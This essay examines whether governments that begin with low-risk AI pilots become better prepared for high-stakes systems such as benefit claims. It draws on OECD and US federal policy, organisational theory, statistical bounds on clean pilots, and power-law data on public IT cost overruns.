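# What Large Public IT Failures Predict About Putting AI into High-Stakes Government Systems

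## The advice to start with low-risk uses, and how it can be tested

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from summarising meetings to flagging suspect benefit claims and helping doctors read medical images. The usual official advice is to start with tasks where a mistake does little harm, gain experience, and move to the serious ones later. This assumes that the early tasks build the ability to handle the later ones. Large public IT projects are an obvious place to test that assumption, because they are the longest record of agencies attempting difficult systems and many of them went badly.

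The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, gives one version of this advice in *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*. It says agencies can succeed by starting with AI in low-risk areas, using their own data or public data, to show value and get quick wins. They would then aim to put the successful systems into full use and, where appropriate, scale them up. The OECD reasons that failures are inevitable and that small controlled experiments make them happen early and cheaply. It cites an estimate that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other projects.

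The OECD's example is Palkeet, the Finnish government's shared service centre for finance and personnel. Palkeet started with robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed clerical steps, and this prepared the way for automation with machine learning. The example is rather weak because Palkeet moved from simple to more complex technology within finance and personnel work, rather than towards decisions that can make someone lose a home or a benefit.

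The UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives much the same advice. Its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) recommends small, clearly defined, low-risk pilots under strong senior ownership, and lists building capability among their benefits. Both bodies present this as good practice drawn from experience, and neither bases it on a comparison of agencies that followed the advice with agencies that did not.

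Low-risk-first adoption means using AI in tasks where errors do little harm before using it where errors do serious harm. An agency hopes to gain capacity this way, meaning the staff, skills, data, contracts, testing and authority it needs to run a system safely and to stop it. Authority is easy to overlook, and an agency may employ excellent data scientists but have nobody with the power to switch off a failing system. Capacity gained on one task helps with another only if there is transfer, the extent to which what people learn in one task improves performance in a different, harder one. An example is how much learning to check AI summaries of their own meetings would help staff check an AI assessment of a disability claim.

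Starting with low-risk uses is different from a staged roll-out, which introduces a system in steps, by site, group of people or function, instead of everywhere at once. Between two steps there may be a stage gate, a decision point at which the agency can stop the project. The National Audit Office advises audit committees to ask how their organisation will decide to stop, scale or redesign a pilot, and it warns of pilots that drift into live use without proper controls. Such pilots move to the next stage without passing through a stage gate.

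### Site, difficulty and harm

Suppose a benefits agency wants AI to assess claims. It could introduce the system in one town before others. It could start everywhere with simple claims, say from single adults with one steady wage, and leave complicated households for later. Or it could use AI to summarise meetings for two years before using it on claims. People describe all three as starting small, but the first limits where the AI is used, the second which claims it assesses, and the third which tasks it does.

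Staging by site limits how many people an error can reach. An error does as much harm to a claimant at the first site as it would after full rollout, but the agency practises on the real task from the start. Staging by difficulty of case limits how often the system encounters situations it handles badly. It does much less to limit harm, since a simple claim wrongly refused leaves the claimant without money just as a complicated one does, and good results on simple claims are weak evidence about harder ones. Staging by severity of harm, which is what low-risk-first adoption amounts to, makes each error less damaging by changing the task. It therefore depends heavily on lessons from one kind of work carrying over to another.

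Introducing a system one site at a time still relies on some lessons from the early sites applying to the full system. The National Audit Office cautions that the move from pilot to full production often exposes deep technical problems, partly because AI may work poorly with legacy systems, the old computer systems that still do essential work and that new systems must connect to. But early sites resemble later ones more closely than low-risk uses resemble high-stakes ones. If a claims system opens smoothly one district at a time, that supports staged roll-outs, but it is almost no evidence that two years of using AI to summarise meetings would help prepare an agency for high-stakes uses.

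### Where the United States draws the line

Starting with low-risk uses of AI requires a way to tell them from high-risk ones. US federal agencies make this distinction under memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management. The memorandum has a single category of "high-impact" AI. According to *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, from the think tank Brookings, this category merges the Biden administration's separate categories for effects on rights and effects on safety.

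The definition has two parts, which Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memo from the director of the federal personnel office, sets out as two questions. Does the AI's output serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action? And does that decision or action have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on one of the interests that OMB names? Those interests are:

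- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information.

If the answer to both questions is yes, the agency must follow the minimum practices listed in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The agency must test the system before deployment and complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its data and its likely effects on people. Someone outside the development team must review the assessment. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for harm, train the staff who operate it and provide a fail-safe to limit damage. People affected by a decision must be able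 to appeal to a human, and users must be able to give feedback. An agency that falls short must stop using the AI unless it has a waiver. Not every agency was ready when the deadline came in April 2026.

An agency-wide analysis of how long past appointments took is a low-risk use. Kupor classes it as generally not high-impact because no individual's job depends on the output. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to help review colonoscopy results and counts that use as high-impact.

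Many uses fall between those two. OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing. Kupor thinks it usually can for résumé screening, provided that an official independently reviews the underlying application and bases the decision on it. If officials merely ratify the AI's output, the use counts as high-impact. So the same software may or may not count as high-impact, depending on how carefully a busy official reads the file. Kupor anticipates this problem to some extent, and tells agencies to look at what justified the decision, not at who signed it. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, nonetheless objects that a tool can heavily influence an outcome and still avoid the high-impact label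 and the safeguards that come with it.

A use of AI that is not "high-impact" under the US definition is not necessarily low-risk. The US category depends on the role that the output plays in a decision, while low risk, as defined above, depends on how much harm an error does. An agency that treats "not high-impact" as "low-risk" could believe it is still starting with low-risk uses when it has already moved on to riskier ones.

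The policy requires the minimum practices only for high-impact uses. It exempts pilots of limited scale and duration, although agencies should apply the practices to them where practicable. An agency that uses AI only for drafting and statistics can therefore do so for years without completing a formal impact assessment or hearing an appeal, even though it will need the capacity to do both later.

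### Whether past IT projects are a fair guide

Four causes of failure recur in audits of public IT, though auditors give them various names. The first is rigid procurement. An agency writes its requirements into a contract before it understands them, and may end up in vendor lock-in, a dependence on a supplier that makes leaving too expensive or slow. The second is integration. Components from different suppliers have to work with one another and with legacy systems, which is hard, especially without a clear systems integrator, the party responsible for making them work together. Third, agencies lose in-house expertise, often by contracting it out, until nobody in government can judge what the suppliers deliver. Fourth, people in charge miss or ignore warnings.

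Evidence of all four appears in both the US and Britain. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has had federal IT management on its list of high-risk areas since 2015. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and for decades its projects have often failed or have cost more and taken longer than planned, according to GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025). GAO blames a lack of discipline in areas such as project planning, requirements definition and oversight. Some of its warnings have also gone unheeded, as agencies and the Office of Management and Budget had yet to act on 463 of the more than 1,800 recommendations GAO had made since 2010. In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) lists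 legacy systems, vendor lock-in and hype among the barriers to digital government, and finds that the public sector needs more people with the right skills.

Using this record to forecast how AI will fare treats past IT projects as a reference class, the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. The forecast is good only if the causes that made the old projects fail also operate in the new ones. Some of those causes, including skills gaps, reliance on outside suppliers and outdated systems, also appear in the OECD's account of obstacles to adopting AI in government. But a skills shortage that keeps an agency from starting is not yet evidence that the same shortage would make a system fail once the agency had started.

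Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, distinguish narrow AI, built for one defined task such as matching faces, from general-purpose AI, which is built on large language models and takes written instructions for almost any task. They argue that findings from one deployment of narrow AI were informative about the next because the task stayed the same. General-purpose AI, they argue, mostly lacks an agreed standard for a correct output, so findings from one use generalise poorly to another. If they are right, this weakens both forecasts from old IT projects and the case for starting with low-risk uses, which depends on applying lessons from one use to another. They reason from the properties of the technology, using policing as their case, and measurements across several deployments would be needed to show how poorly findings generalise.

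An AI pilot also costs less to start than a large IT programme. The OECD estimates that licences for a six-month pilot on the scale of Australia's, with 7,600 staff, would cost about $1.37 million. A purchase of that size has little in common with a programme that takes years to build and must replace a working payments system. But tax authorities told the OECD that while pilots are cheap and easy, costs can rise steeply once an agency extends the AI more widely. Old IT projects are therefore probably a poor guide to the low-risk pilot but a better guide to the high-stakes system that follows, when the AI has to connect to case files, payments and appeals. That would weaken the case for starting with low-risk uses, because the pilot would give an agency little practice in the procurement and integration that caused so much of the earlier trouble.

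Even where the causes match, the famous cases are a biased sample, because systems that run for twenty years without major problems rarely get an inquiry. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee illustrates the "mixed results" of earlier British programmes with four examples, all of which went wrong: the National Programme for IT in the health service, the care.data scheme, the identity service GOV.UK Verify, and the Post Office's Horizon system.

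Suppose that 20 of 100 projects failed, and that the agency had lost its in-house experts in 16 of those 20. Inquiries into the failures would find lost expertise in 80% of them, but whether the loss made failure more likely depends on how many successful projects had lost their experts too. If 64 of the 80 successes had, a reader who concluded from the inquiries that losing experts is dangerous would be wrong, because 16 of the 80 projects that lost them failed, which is 20%, the same rate as for all projects. If only 8 of the successes had, the failure rate would be 67% (16 of 24) for projects that lost their experts and about 5% (4 of 76) for the others.

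The four British cases also failed in different ways. A project can run over budget, be late or never be delivered, and the loss is mostly money and time. It can also go into daily use and do harm, as Horizon did in a miscarriage of justice that affected thousands of people. Such harm is the greater worry for AI in benefits or policing, and a high rate of overruns, delays and cancellations does not by itself predict it.

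A direct test of the advice would compare two groups of agencies, one that began with low-risk uses and one that began with high-stakes uses, on how safely they ran their high-stakes systems some years later. The groups would have to be alike in other respects, since cautious agencies may both start small and run everything more carefully. Records for such a test are scarce. When the OECD tried to trace AI uses it had described in earlier work, it found few updated reports on how the pilots had turned out. Even the share of projects in use is uncertain. In a European Commission collection of nearly 1,500 cases, 58% were still in planning, development or pilot, while in a database for Latin America and the Caribbean, 70% were already implemented. The OECD attributes the gap largely to method, because researchers built the Latin American database from public information, which may leave out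 plans and pilots.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Theories of learning and of organisations give reasons to expect transfer or to doubt it. Statistics on large numbers of projects include successes, but they mostly measure cost and delay. Inquiries examine causes in depth, though only for one disaster at a time. Histories of systems whose output officials trusted when it was wrong show the harm that can follow delivery, and staged roll-outs show what agencies did when they reached a gate. Experiments can isolate a single mechanism, such as how people respond to a machine's advice or to a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not), but they do so in simplified settings. Audits and inventories of government AI examine the technology itself, but so far cover only a few years.

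## Why practice on easy tasks might or might not prepare an agency for hard ones

An agency that starts with low-risk uses of AI spends time on them now in the hope of being better prepared later. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), an essay about the US federal government from the research organisation Forethought, makes a detailed case that this time is well spent. It argues that slow adoption today makes rushed adoption more likely later.

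An agency that adopts AI gradually has time to build expertise, develop its own tools, pay for safeguards and test systems repeatedly. It can also put the savings from early systems into managing later ones. The pressure to automate will probably keep growing, and a conspicuous failure or a new administration that wants AI everywhere may push an agency that has waited to buy systems in a hurry with little testing. Vaintrob also expects buying AI to get harder. The government will have less bargaining power if only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and it will be less able to oversee them if its own skills fall further behind theirs. Later systems will also be more capable and more likely to act on their own, which makes them more dangerous to deploy without thorough testing.

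Vaintrob cautions that steady adoption could backfire if it makes officials less alert to the risks of AI, or leads them to want more automation than the government can safely handle. The same uneventful years that build skill could also have either effect.

The reinvestment step is doubtful. In *AI in government*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Lewis (2026) writes that US budgeting rules often prevent agencies from keeping what they save. The savings may also be small. The federal personnel office could use AI to extract data from scanned retirement files, but processing would take almost as long overall while staff still had to fetch the paper records from underground storage in Pennsylvania. Lewis nonetheless recommends starting with pilots in lower-risk work, such as search, summaries and drafting, to build "institutional muscle", alongside structural reform, because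 without it gains in one workflow fail to spread.

Adoption has also sped up since Vaintrob wrote. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that the pace and scope of adoption have grown in recent years, but that a handful of large agencies still account for most of the use. Smaller agencies are therefore probably most at risk of a late rush.

A more basic problem is that this argument is about when to start and how fast to go, not which tasks should come first. An agency could start early on disability claims and still go slowly, using AI in one office, with officials making every decision. Vaintrob recommends encouraging staff to experiment with low-risk AI, but also wants the government to build the capacity to test AI for high-stakes uses.

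### Which knowledge carries over

The main theoretical support for transfer from easy tasks to harder ones is absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. They start from the psychology of individuals, who remember new things by linking them to what they already know. In one comparison they cite, students who already knew Pascal learned a second programming language, LISP, much more effectively than students who began with LISP, partly because they already understood the underlying concepts.

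Officials who have spent a year checking AI summaries might have a similar advantage. They would know that a model can state falsehoods fluently, and they would probably ask better questions about a supplier's test results for a claims system. Cohen and Levinthal also argue that such knowledge accumulates, because what a firm learns in one period makes it easier to learn more in the next. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it no longer recognises the signs that it should invest again. This effect, which they call "lockout", is a second reason for Vaintrob's worry about waiting, and it applies even without a crisis.

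The theory has conditions that a typical pilot may not meet. One is that the learner must practise long enough. Cohen and Levinthal cite the psychologist Harry Harlow's suggestion that when practice on one type of problem stops before the learner has reliably mastered it, little carries over to the next. An agency that runs a three-month pilot and then disbands the team has probably stopped too soon. Another condition is that the tasks must be related. Learning by doing makes a firm better at what it already does, but adds little to the variety of knowledge it needs for something relatively new. Summarising meetings and assessing disability claims both require staff to deal with the typical mistakes of language models, data protection and contracts with AI suppliers. But summarising meetings doesn't teach them how eligibility rules interact, how to recover a wrong payment or how to hear an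 appeal.

The right people also have to learn from the practice. Firms often rely on a few specialists to follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal argue that this may not be enough, because the colleagues need some background to use what they hear. An AI team at headquarters could run ten good pilots while the caseworkers who will later use the claims system learn nothing.

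Agencies may not be able to make up for a lack of practice by hiring experts when they need them. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that firms can hire expertise quickly, since much of the relevant knowledge is about the firm itself, and new technical staff take a long time to acquire it. This counts against one of Vaintrob's fallback plans, which is to keep teams of outside AI experts on standby for a crisis. A commenter on *The AI Adoption Gap* on the web forum LessWrong also argued that tools outsiders prepare in advance would still have to go through approval, procurement and staff training during the crisis.

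Cohen and Levinthal developed their theory to explain innovation in companies and tested it on research and development spending. A company can be excellent at absorbing new technology and still run a dangerous plant badly. The theory therefore gives fair reason to expect that technical understanding will carry over from easy tasks to hard ones, but much weaker reason to expect that the authority to stop a failing system will.

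### How success can mislead

In *The Myopia of Learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) accept that experience usually improves performance and that lessons can carry over from one activity to another. But they worry that the same learning processes lead organisations to neglect the long run, the larger system and the possibility of failure.

As people settle into work they are good at, they fail less often. If they judge other kinds of work by that experience, they will considerably overestimate their chances of success. People also tend to credit their successes to ability and their failures to bad luck. Organisations then promote those who have succeeded, so the managers who decide on the next step have often learned from experience to underestimate risk. For example, the official who ran a smooth summarisation pilot is an obvious choice to lead the claims project.

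The problem is worst with rare disasters. Levinthal and March use the example of nuclear safety, where almost nobody has lived through a major accident, so most engineers probably come to overestimate their ability to prevent one. Experiments on how people respond to near misses directly test part of this mechanism.

Success can also keep an organisation from trying new activities. As it gets better at one activity, it does more of it and gives up more by switching to another. Levinthal and March call this a competency trap. Ford became so specialised in making the Model T cheaply that it had to shut its factory for a considerable time to switch to the Model A. An agency in this trap would become very good at AI drafting but never build an appeals process. It would miss an opportunity but do little direct harm, whereas the overconfident agency would move on to claims too soon. Both outcomes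 are consistent with the theory, so it is hard to refute unless one says in advance which to expect. Strong political pressure to automate would presumably make overconfidence more likely.

A pilot could also look better than it is because caseworkers quietly correct the AI's mistakes. Levinthal and March argue that when people at the bottom of an organisation adapt to a problem, they relieve the pressure on those at the top to fix it. Here, managers see good results and conclude that the system works, even though staff could not keep correcting its mistakes by hand if the workload grew from a few thousand documents to several million.

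This is consistent with the theory of absorptive capacity, because an agency can gain both real skill and unwarranted confidence from the same pilot. It is in trouble if the confidence grows faster than the skill. Levinthal and March give reasons why that might happen, but their paper is theoretical and does not measure how often it does.

### Capacity that exists on paper

An agency can also look competent and still fail when it has real work to do. *Capability Traps?* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2010) describes how governments in poor countries can go through repeated reforms without gaining the capacity to carry out their policies. The paper attributes this partly to "isomorphic mimicry", in which an organisation copies the outward forms of successful ones, such as their policies and structures, and so hides its inability to do the work. The other part of its explanation is "premature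 load bearing", in which reformers give the organisation tasks that are too complex or burdensome too soon, and the strain weakens what capacity it had.

*The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing* (Pritchett, 2019) compares World Bank estimates of how long a construction permit would take in each country if a firm followed the law with how long firms told the Bank theirs had taken. The legal time averaged about 190 days, while the median reported time was about 30. In Sudan in 2014, the legal time was 270 days, yet 101 of 108 firms got their permit in under 15 days. Pritchett interprets most such quick permits in weak states as deals that got around the rules.

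Pritchett and three co-authors found that in the countries with the weakest administrations, an extra 100 days of legal requirements went with a larger share of quick permits, even though stricter rules should make them rarer. Stricter regulation appeared to reduce compliance in all countries that scored below 4 on a 10-point scale of state capability. Pritchett's explanation is that officials cannot enforce an unrealistic law, so they get used to letting people evade it, and the habit is then very hard to break.

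These are associations across countries, and countries with long legal procedures may differ from others in ways that also affect compliance. A benefits agency in Ohio or Leeds is also very different from a permit office in Sudan, and the pressure on its staff is more likely to come from a backlog than from a firm seeking a favour. But the agency could have a similar problem. If a rule requires an official to review every AI recommendation, and the agency has only enough staff to review a tenth of them properly, the reviewers will probably approve most of the rest unread. The records would show full compliance, and nobody would see a need for more reviewers.

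The idea of premature load bearing partly supports starting with low-risk uses, since it implies that agencies should build capacity before they rely on it. Mimicry is a reason to doubt that low-risk pilots build that capacity. After several pilots, an agency may have an AI strategy, a governance board and a long list of completed projects, but a board that has never had to stop a system managers wanted to keep. The agency will find out whether the board can stop one only when it takes on work where doing so would have serious consequences.

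### Whether people can learn to run tightly coupled systems safely

Some systems may be dangerous however gradually an organisation works up to them. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued this after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and his argument became known as normal accident theory. It applies to systems whose parts interact in complex ways that designers and operators cannot fully foresee, and are also tightly coupled, so a fault in one part spreads before anyone has time to understand it and step in. Perrow thought serious accidents in such systems were inevitable, and that backup devices could make matters worse by adding complexity. If that is right, an agency that has run such a system for a year without an accident may have learned little about whether it is safe.

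The opposing view, high-reliability theory, came from researchers who studied organisations that do hazardous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attributed this safety record to technical expertise, a high priority on safety, close attention to problems and a habit of learning. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that US Navy carriers perform well with a young and largely inexperienced crew. Half of the officers change each year, and the crew has to rebuild its working organisation about every eighteen months. This suggests that training and routines can partly make up for long experience, which should encourage government agencies that struggle to keep skilled staff. But carrier crews train by launching and landing aircraft, which is the job itself, so their record is better evidence for practising a hard task under supervision than for practising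 an easier one first.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that both sides classified whole industries without looking closely enough at how engineers had designed the systems. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet commercial aircraft have a remarkably low accident rate and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident. He put manufacturing at the other end of his chart, although many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. High-reliability researchers cited air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that people had learned to run safely. Leveson and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors, limited how one sector can affect another, and kept aircraft far enough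 apart to leave time to correct a controller's mistake.

On this view, an agency can choose how tightly to couple its AI to everything else. A model that flags a claim for an official to review within a week is loosely coupled to the payment. If the same model suspends the payment overnight and notifies the tax and housing offices, the coupling is tight, and an error can do damage before anyone sees it. An agency could therefore start with real claims and a loosely coupled design. But Leveson and colleagues warn that such designs are often less efficient, and efficiency is usually a large part of why an agency wanted AI. As the system grows, the agency will be tempted to remove the delays. If it does, its experience with the slower version will be a poorer guide to the faster one.

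A second check helps less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers launched in cold weather partly because they trusted a backup seal, which failed along with the first. Similarly, if a human reviewer relies on the AI's summary of a case, an error in that summary can lead both the AI and the reviewer to the wrong decision.

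Isolating a pilot from other systems also has a drawback. Levinthal and March point out that loose coupling makes it easier to find the cause of a problem but harder for the rest of the organisation to notice it. Tight coupling has the opposite effect. A pilot that runs separately from payments and appeals is easy to understand, but it cannot reveal faults that arise only when the AI is connected to those systems.

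### What a pilot without errors can show

The weight that a clean pilot can bear is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the chance of a serious error in any one case, and assume that it is the same for every case and that errors occur independently. The chance of getting through n cases without an error is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

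(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If an agency tries a system on 3,000 simple cases and finds no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, 8 million cases would produce 8,000 serious errors. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the pilot is too small to show it. The agency would need 300,000 cases without a serious error to lower the bound to 80 errors in 8 million.

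The calculation also assumes that the agency notices every error, but someone whose claim the system wrongly refuses may give up. If the agency would notice only one serious error in five, 3,000 cases with no noticed errors put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.5%, or 40,000 errors in 8 million cases. It further assumes that the cases are independent. Cases from one office in one month are likely to resemble one another, so the agency learns less from 3,000 of them than it would from 3,000 cases from around the country.

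A larger problem is that the bound covers only the kinds of case that were in the pilot. Suppose that 80% of the 8 million cases are simple and 20% are complicated, and that the pilot included only simple ones, much as Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, began with simple claims. The 0.1% bound then allows up to 6,400 errors in the 6.4 million simple cases, but it doesn't limit errors in the 1.6 million complicated ones. The pilot's results would be equally likely whether the error rate in complicated cases is 0.1%, which would mean 1,600 errors, or 10%, which would mean 160,000. Running another million simple cases would not help. Officials may have other reasons to think the system will handle complicated cases just as well, but those reasons have to come from outside the pilot.

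If the agency had picked its 3,000 cases at random, about 600 of them would have been complicated. If the AI had made no errors on those 600, the upper bound on q would be 3/600, or 0.5%, which still allows 8,000 errors but rules out 160,000. To test the AI without putting claimants at risk, the agency can run it on complicated cases without acting on the output and compare the results with officials' decisions, although this will miss any mistakes that the officials also make.

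An agency that has used AI only for low-risk work, such as summarising meetings, has not tested it on any claims. A clean record on that work is therefore no evidence of how often the system would get claims wrong. The agency may have gained useful capacity, but it would have to show this another way, for example by having its staff find errors planted in test claims.

### Predictions that later evidence can test

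When an agency rolls out a single system in stages, staff practise on the real task, so the roll-out meets some of the conditions in these theories almost automatically. An agency that starts with low-risk uses has to plan to meet those conditions. The table shows when either kind of staging should work under each theory, and what evidence would count against the theory.

| Theory | Staging should work if | Evidence against the theory |
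|---|---|---|
| Gradual adoption (Vaintrob) | The agency turns early time and savings into expertise, safeguards and testing | Early starters are no better prepared for high-stakes work than late starters |
| Absorptive capacity (Cohen and Levinthal) | The early task is closely related to the later one, practice continues until staff have mastered it, and the future users take part | Agencies with long, closely related experience do no better than newcomers |
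| Myopia of learning (Levinthal and March) | The agency looks for failures as hard after a long success as before it | Agencies under pressure to automate keep their checks just as strict after long clean records |
| Capability traps (Pritchett and colleagues) | Each stage puts real demands on the agency's controls, and the next waits until they have held | Agencies that take on heavy duties with few staff still carry out their checks properly |
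| Normal accidents (Perrow) | The full system has simple interactions or loose coupling | Complex, tightly coupled systems run at full scale for decades without serious accidents |
| High reliability (La Porte, Roberts and others) | Staff practise the hazardous task itself, and managers put safety first | Organisations with these habits have as many accidents as others doing equally hazardous work |
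| Design for safety (Leveson and colleagues) | The agency keeps enough delay and separation in the design to catch errors as the system grows | Among systems with similar hazards, looser designs are no safer |

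## Statistics on the cost and delay of public IT projects

A McKinsey analysis of nearly 3,000 public-sector IT projects found that over 80% ran late and that the average cost overrun was 108%. Fast Company's *Why government's AI dreams keep turning into digital nightmares* cites these figures in arguing that most government AI projects will fail. The article advises inexperienced agencies to begin with trials whose failure would not disrupt critical operations.

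The figure for delays comes from McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects*. McKinsey, a consulting firm, worked with Oxford Global Projects to analyse more than 6,000 public and private projects that finished between 2001 and 2017. More than 80% of the public projects ran late, compared with just over half of the private ones. Nearly half of the public projects went over budget, compared with about a third of the private ones. The text puts the average public-sector overrun at nearly three times the private one, but does not give the 108% figure. An average near that is plausible, though it is a poor guide to the overrun on a typical project.

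### Typical projects and extreme ones

*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) studied 1,355 public-sector IT projects, which on average had a budget of $130 million and lasted 35 months. The data came from freedom of information requests to 26 US federal departments, reports by the US Government Accountability Office and its counterparts abroad, and agencies' own documents. The typical project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned.

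Overruns have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more common than a bell curve implies. Of the projects studied, 18% ran more than 25% over budget, and the median project in this group cost 130% more than planned and took 41% longer. A bell curve would put 99.3% of projects between 30% under budget and 25% over it, and only about 0.35% above that range, roughly one-fiftieth of the actual share.

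Projects that used standard software were the most likely to end up in the extreme group. About a quarter of them did, compared with 18% of projects that used custom-built software. McKinsey, by contrast, suggests that agencies could reduce risk by replacing old systems with more off-the-shelf products. The higher rate for standard software is a reason to doubt that AI will be easy to install because an agency buys it ready-made.

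### The power law

For *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues assembled a larger dataset of 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost $56.5 billion in total. About half came from 104 US government agencies and the rest from firms. The dataset includes both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of the projects.

The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, and the mean was 1.8. For public projects alone, the median was also 1.0, but the mean was 2.1, an average overrun of about 110%. A few projects with very large overruns pulled the mean far above the median.

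Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that, above X = 2, overruns follow a power law:

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)

In this form, α is about 1.3. The paper gives 2.3 because that is the exponent for the probability density, which is larger by one. Each doubling of x multiplies the share of projects above x by 2^(−1.3), or about 0.41. So about 41% of the projects that cost more than twice their budget cost more than four times their budget, and about 41% of those cost more than eight times.

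A power law in this form has a finite mean only if α is above 1 and a finite variance only if α is above 2, so at 1.3 the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The standard deviation of a sample never converges as more projects are added, because eventually one is extreme enough to change it. The sample mean does converge, but slowly. The largest overrun tends to grow roughly as n^0.77, where n is the number of projects, so a sample ten times as large should have a worst overrun about six times as large.

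Average overruns calculated from small samples are unreliable and usually too low. Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and conclude that the average overrun cannot be calculated, because the fitted exponent in part of the extreme tail is low enough to make the mean infinite. That conclusion is less safe, because their best fit to the whole tail has a finite mean and no agency has an infinite budget.

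The paper originally stated that 26.5% of observations were in the tail, which a reader could easily take to mean that more than a quarter of all projects cost over twice their budget. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) explain in *Author's clarification* that the percentage refers only to the 1,870 projects that went over budget. Of these, 495 cost more than twice their budget, which is 10.6% of all 4,677 projects. The clarification does not affect the exponent.

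With the corrected share, the power law gives:

P(X > x) = 0.106 × (x/2)^(−1.3), for x above 2

For comparison, a bell curve with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8 puts the same share of projects above twice their budget as the power law does. On the bell curve, five times the budget is (5 − 1)/0.8 = 5 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance that a project costs more than that is about 1 in 3.5 million. Under the power law, the chance is 0.106 × 2.5^(−1.3), or about 1 in 31.

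| Actual cost | Projects per 1,000 under the power law | Projects per 1,000 under the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 times budget | 106 | 106 |
| More than 3 times budget | 62 | 6 |
| More than 5 times budget | 32 | 0.0003 |
| More than 10 times budget | 13 | practically 0 |

McKinsey reports that 14% of public projects cost at least twice their budget and 4% cost at least five times their budget, which fits this pattern. Starting from 14%, the power law predicts 0.14 × 2.5^(−1.3), or 4.3%, at five times the budget. The two datasets probably share many projects, so this result shows they are consistent but doesn't independently confirm the power law.

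### Whether connected parts explain the extremes

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. A problem in one part forces changes in others, which force further changes. They compare this to a forest fire, where the damage from one lightning strike depends on how many clusters of trees are next to each other.

They tested the idea by simulating a project with 300 components, each with a planned cost of one unit. One component could affect 75 others, another could affect 25, and 150 more could each affect between one and five. The other 148 could affect none. Each run picked one component at random and gave it an overrun of between 0.1 and 280 units. The same overrun was then added to every component that component could affect, and to every component those could affect in turn. Over 5,000 runs, the total costs were consistent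 with a power law with an exponent similar to that of the real data.

The simulation shows that the mechanism could produce a power law, but it is much weaker evidence that the mechanism produced the one seen in real projects. The simulated power law begins at about 29 times the budget, while the real one begins at twice the budget. The researchers based the uneven pattern of connections on studies of real systems, but had no evidence about how much of an overrun passes from one component to the next. They also assumed that nobody intervened to stop the spread. They acknowledge that they have not tested the mechanism on real projects.

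If they are right, Leveson and colleagues' argument for loosely coupled designs would apply to building a system as well as running it. But a project that is loosely coupled during development can produce a system that is tightly coupled in operation. For example, a team might build an AI model for flagging claims separately from the payment system, at little cost, and then connect the two so that a flag stops payments automatically.

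### Official figures for 2025 and 2026

Britain's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA, 2026) publishes ratings of how likely the government's largest projects are to meet their objectives on time and within cost. Of the 189 projects at the end of March 2026, 29 were rated green, 109 amber and 34 red, and 17 were exempt. Only 22 were classed as information and communications technology, with a combined lifetime cost of £42.5 billion, though many of the others have large digital components. NISTA reports similar ratings across its categories, so digital projects are rated about the same as roads or military equipment.

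A red rating officially means that success "appears to be unachievable", as quoted in Highways Magazine, but NISTA says it does not mean a project will fail. The ratings are forecasts, and the official in charge of a project supplies its rating unless NISTA has reviewed or supported the project in the previous six months. During the year, 42 projects left the list, including 26 that reported delivering their objectives and seven that closed early. Most of the 42 were green or amber, so their departure raised the share of red among the rest. The government cut the list to about 80 projects in April 2026, so next year's percentages will not be comparable.

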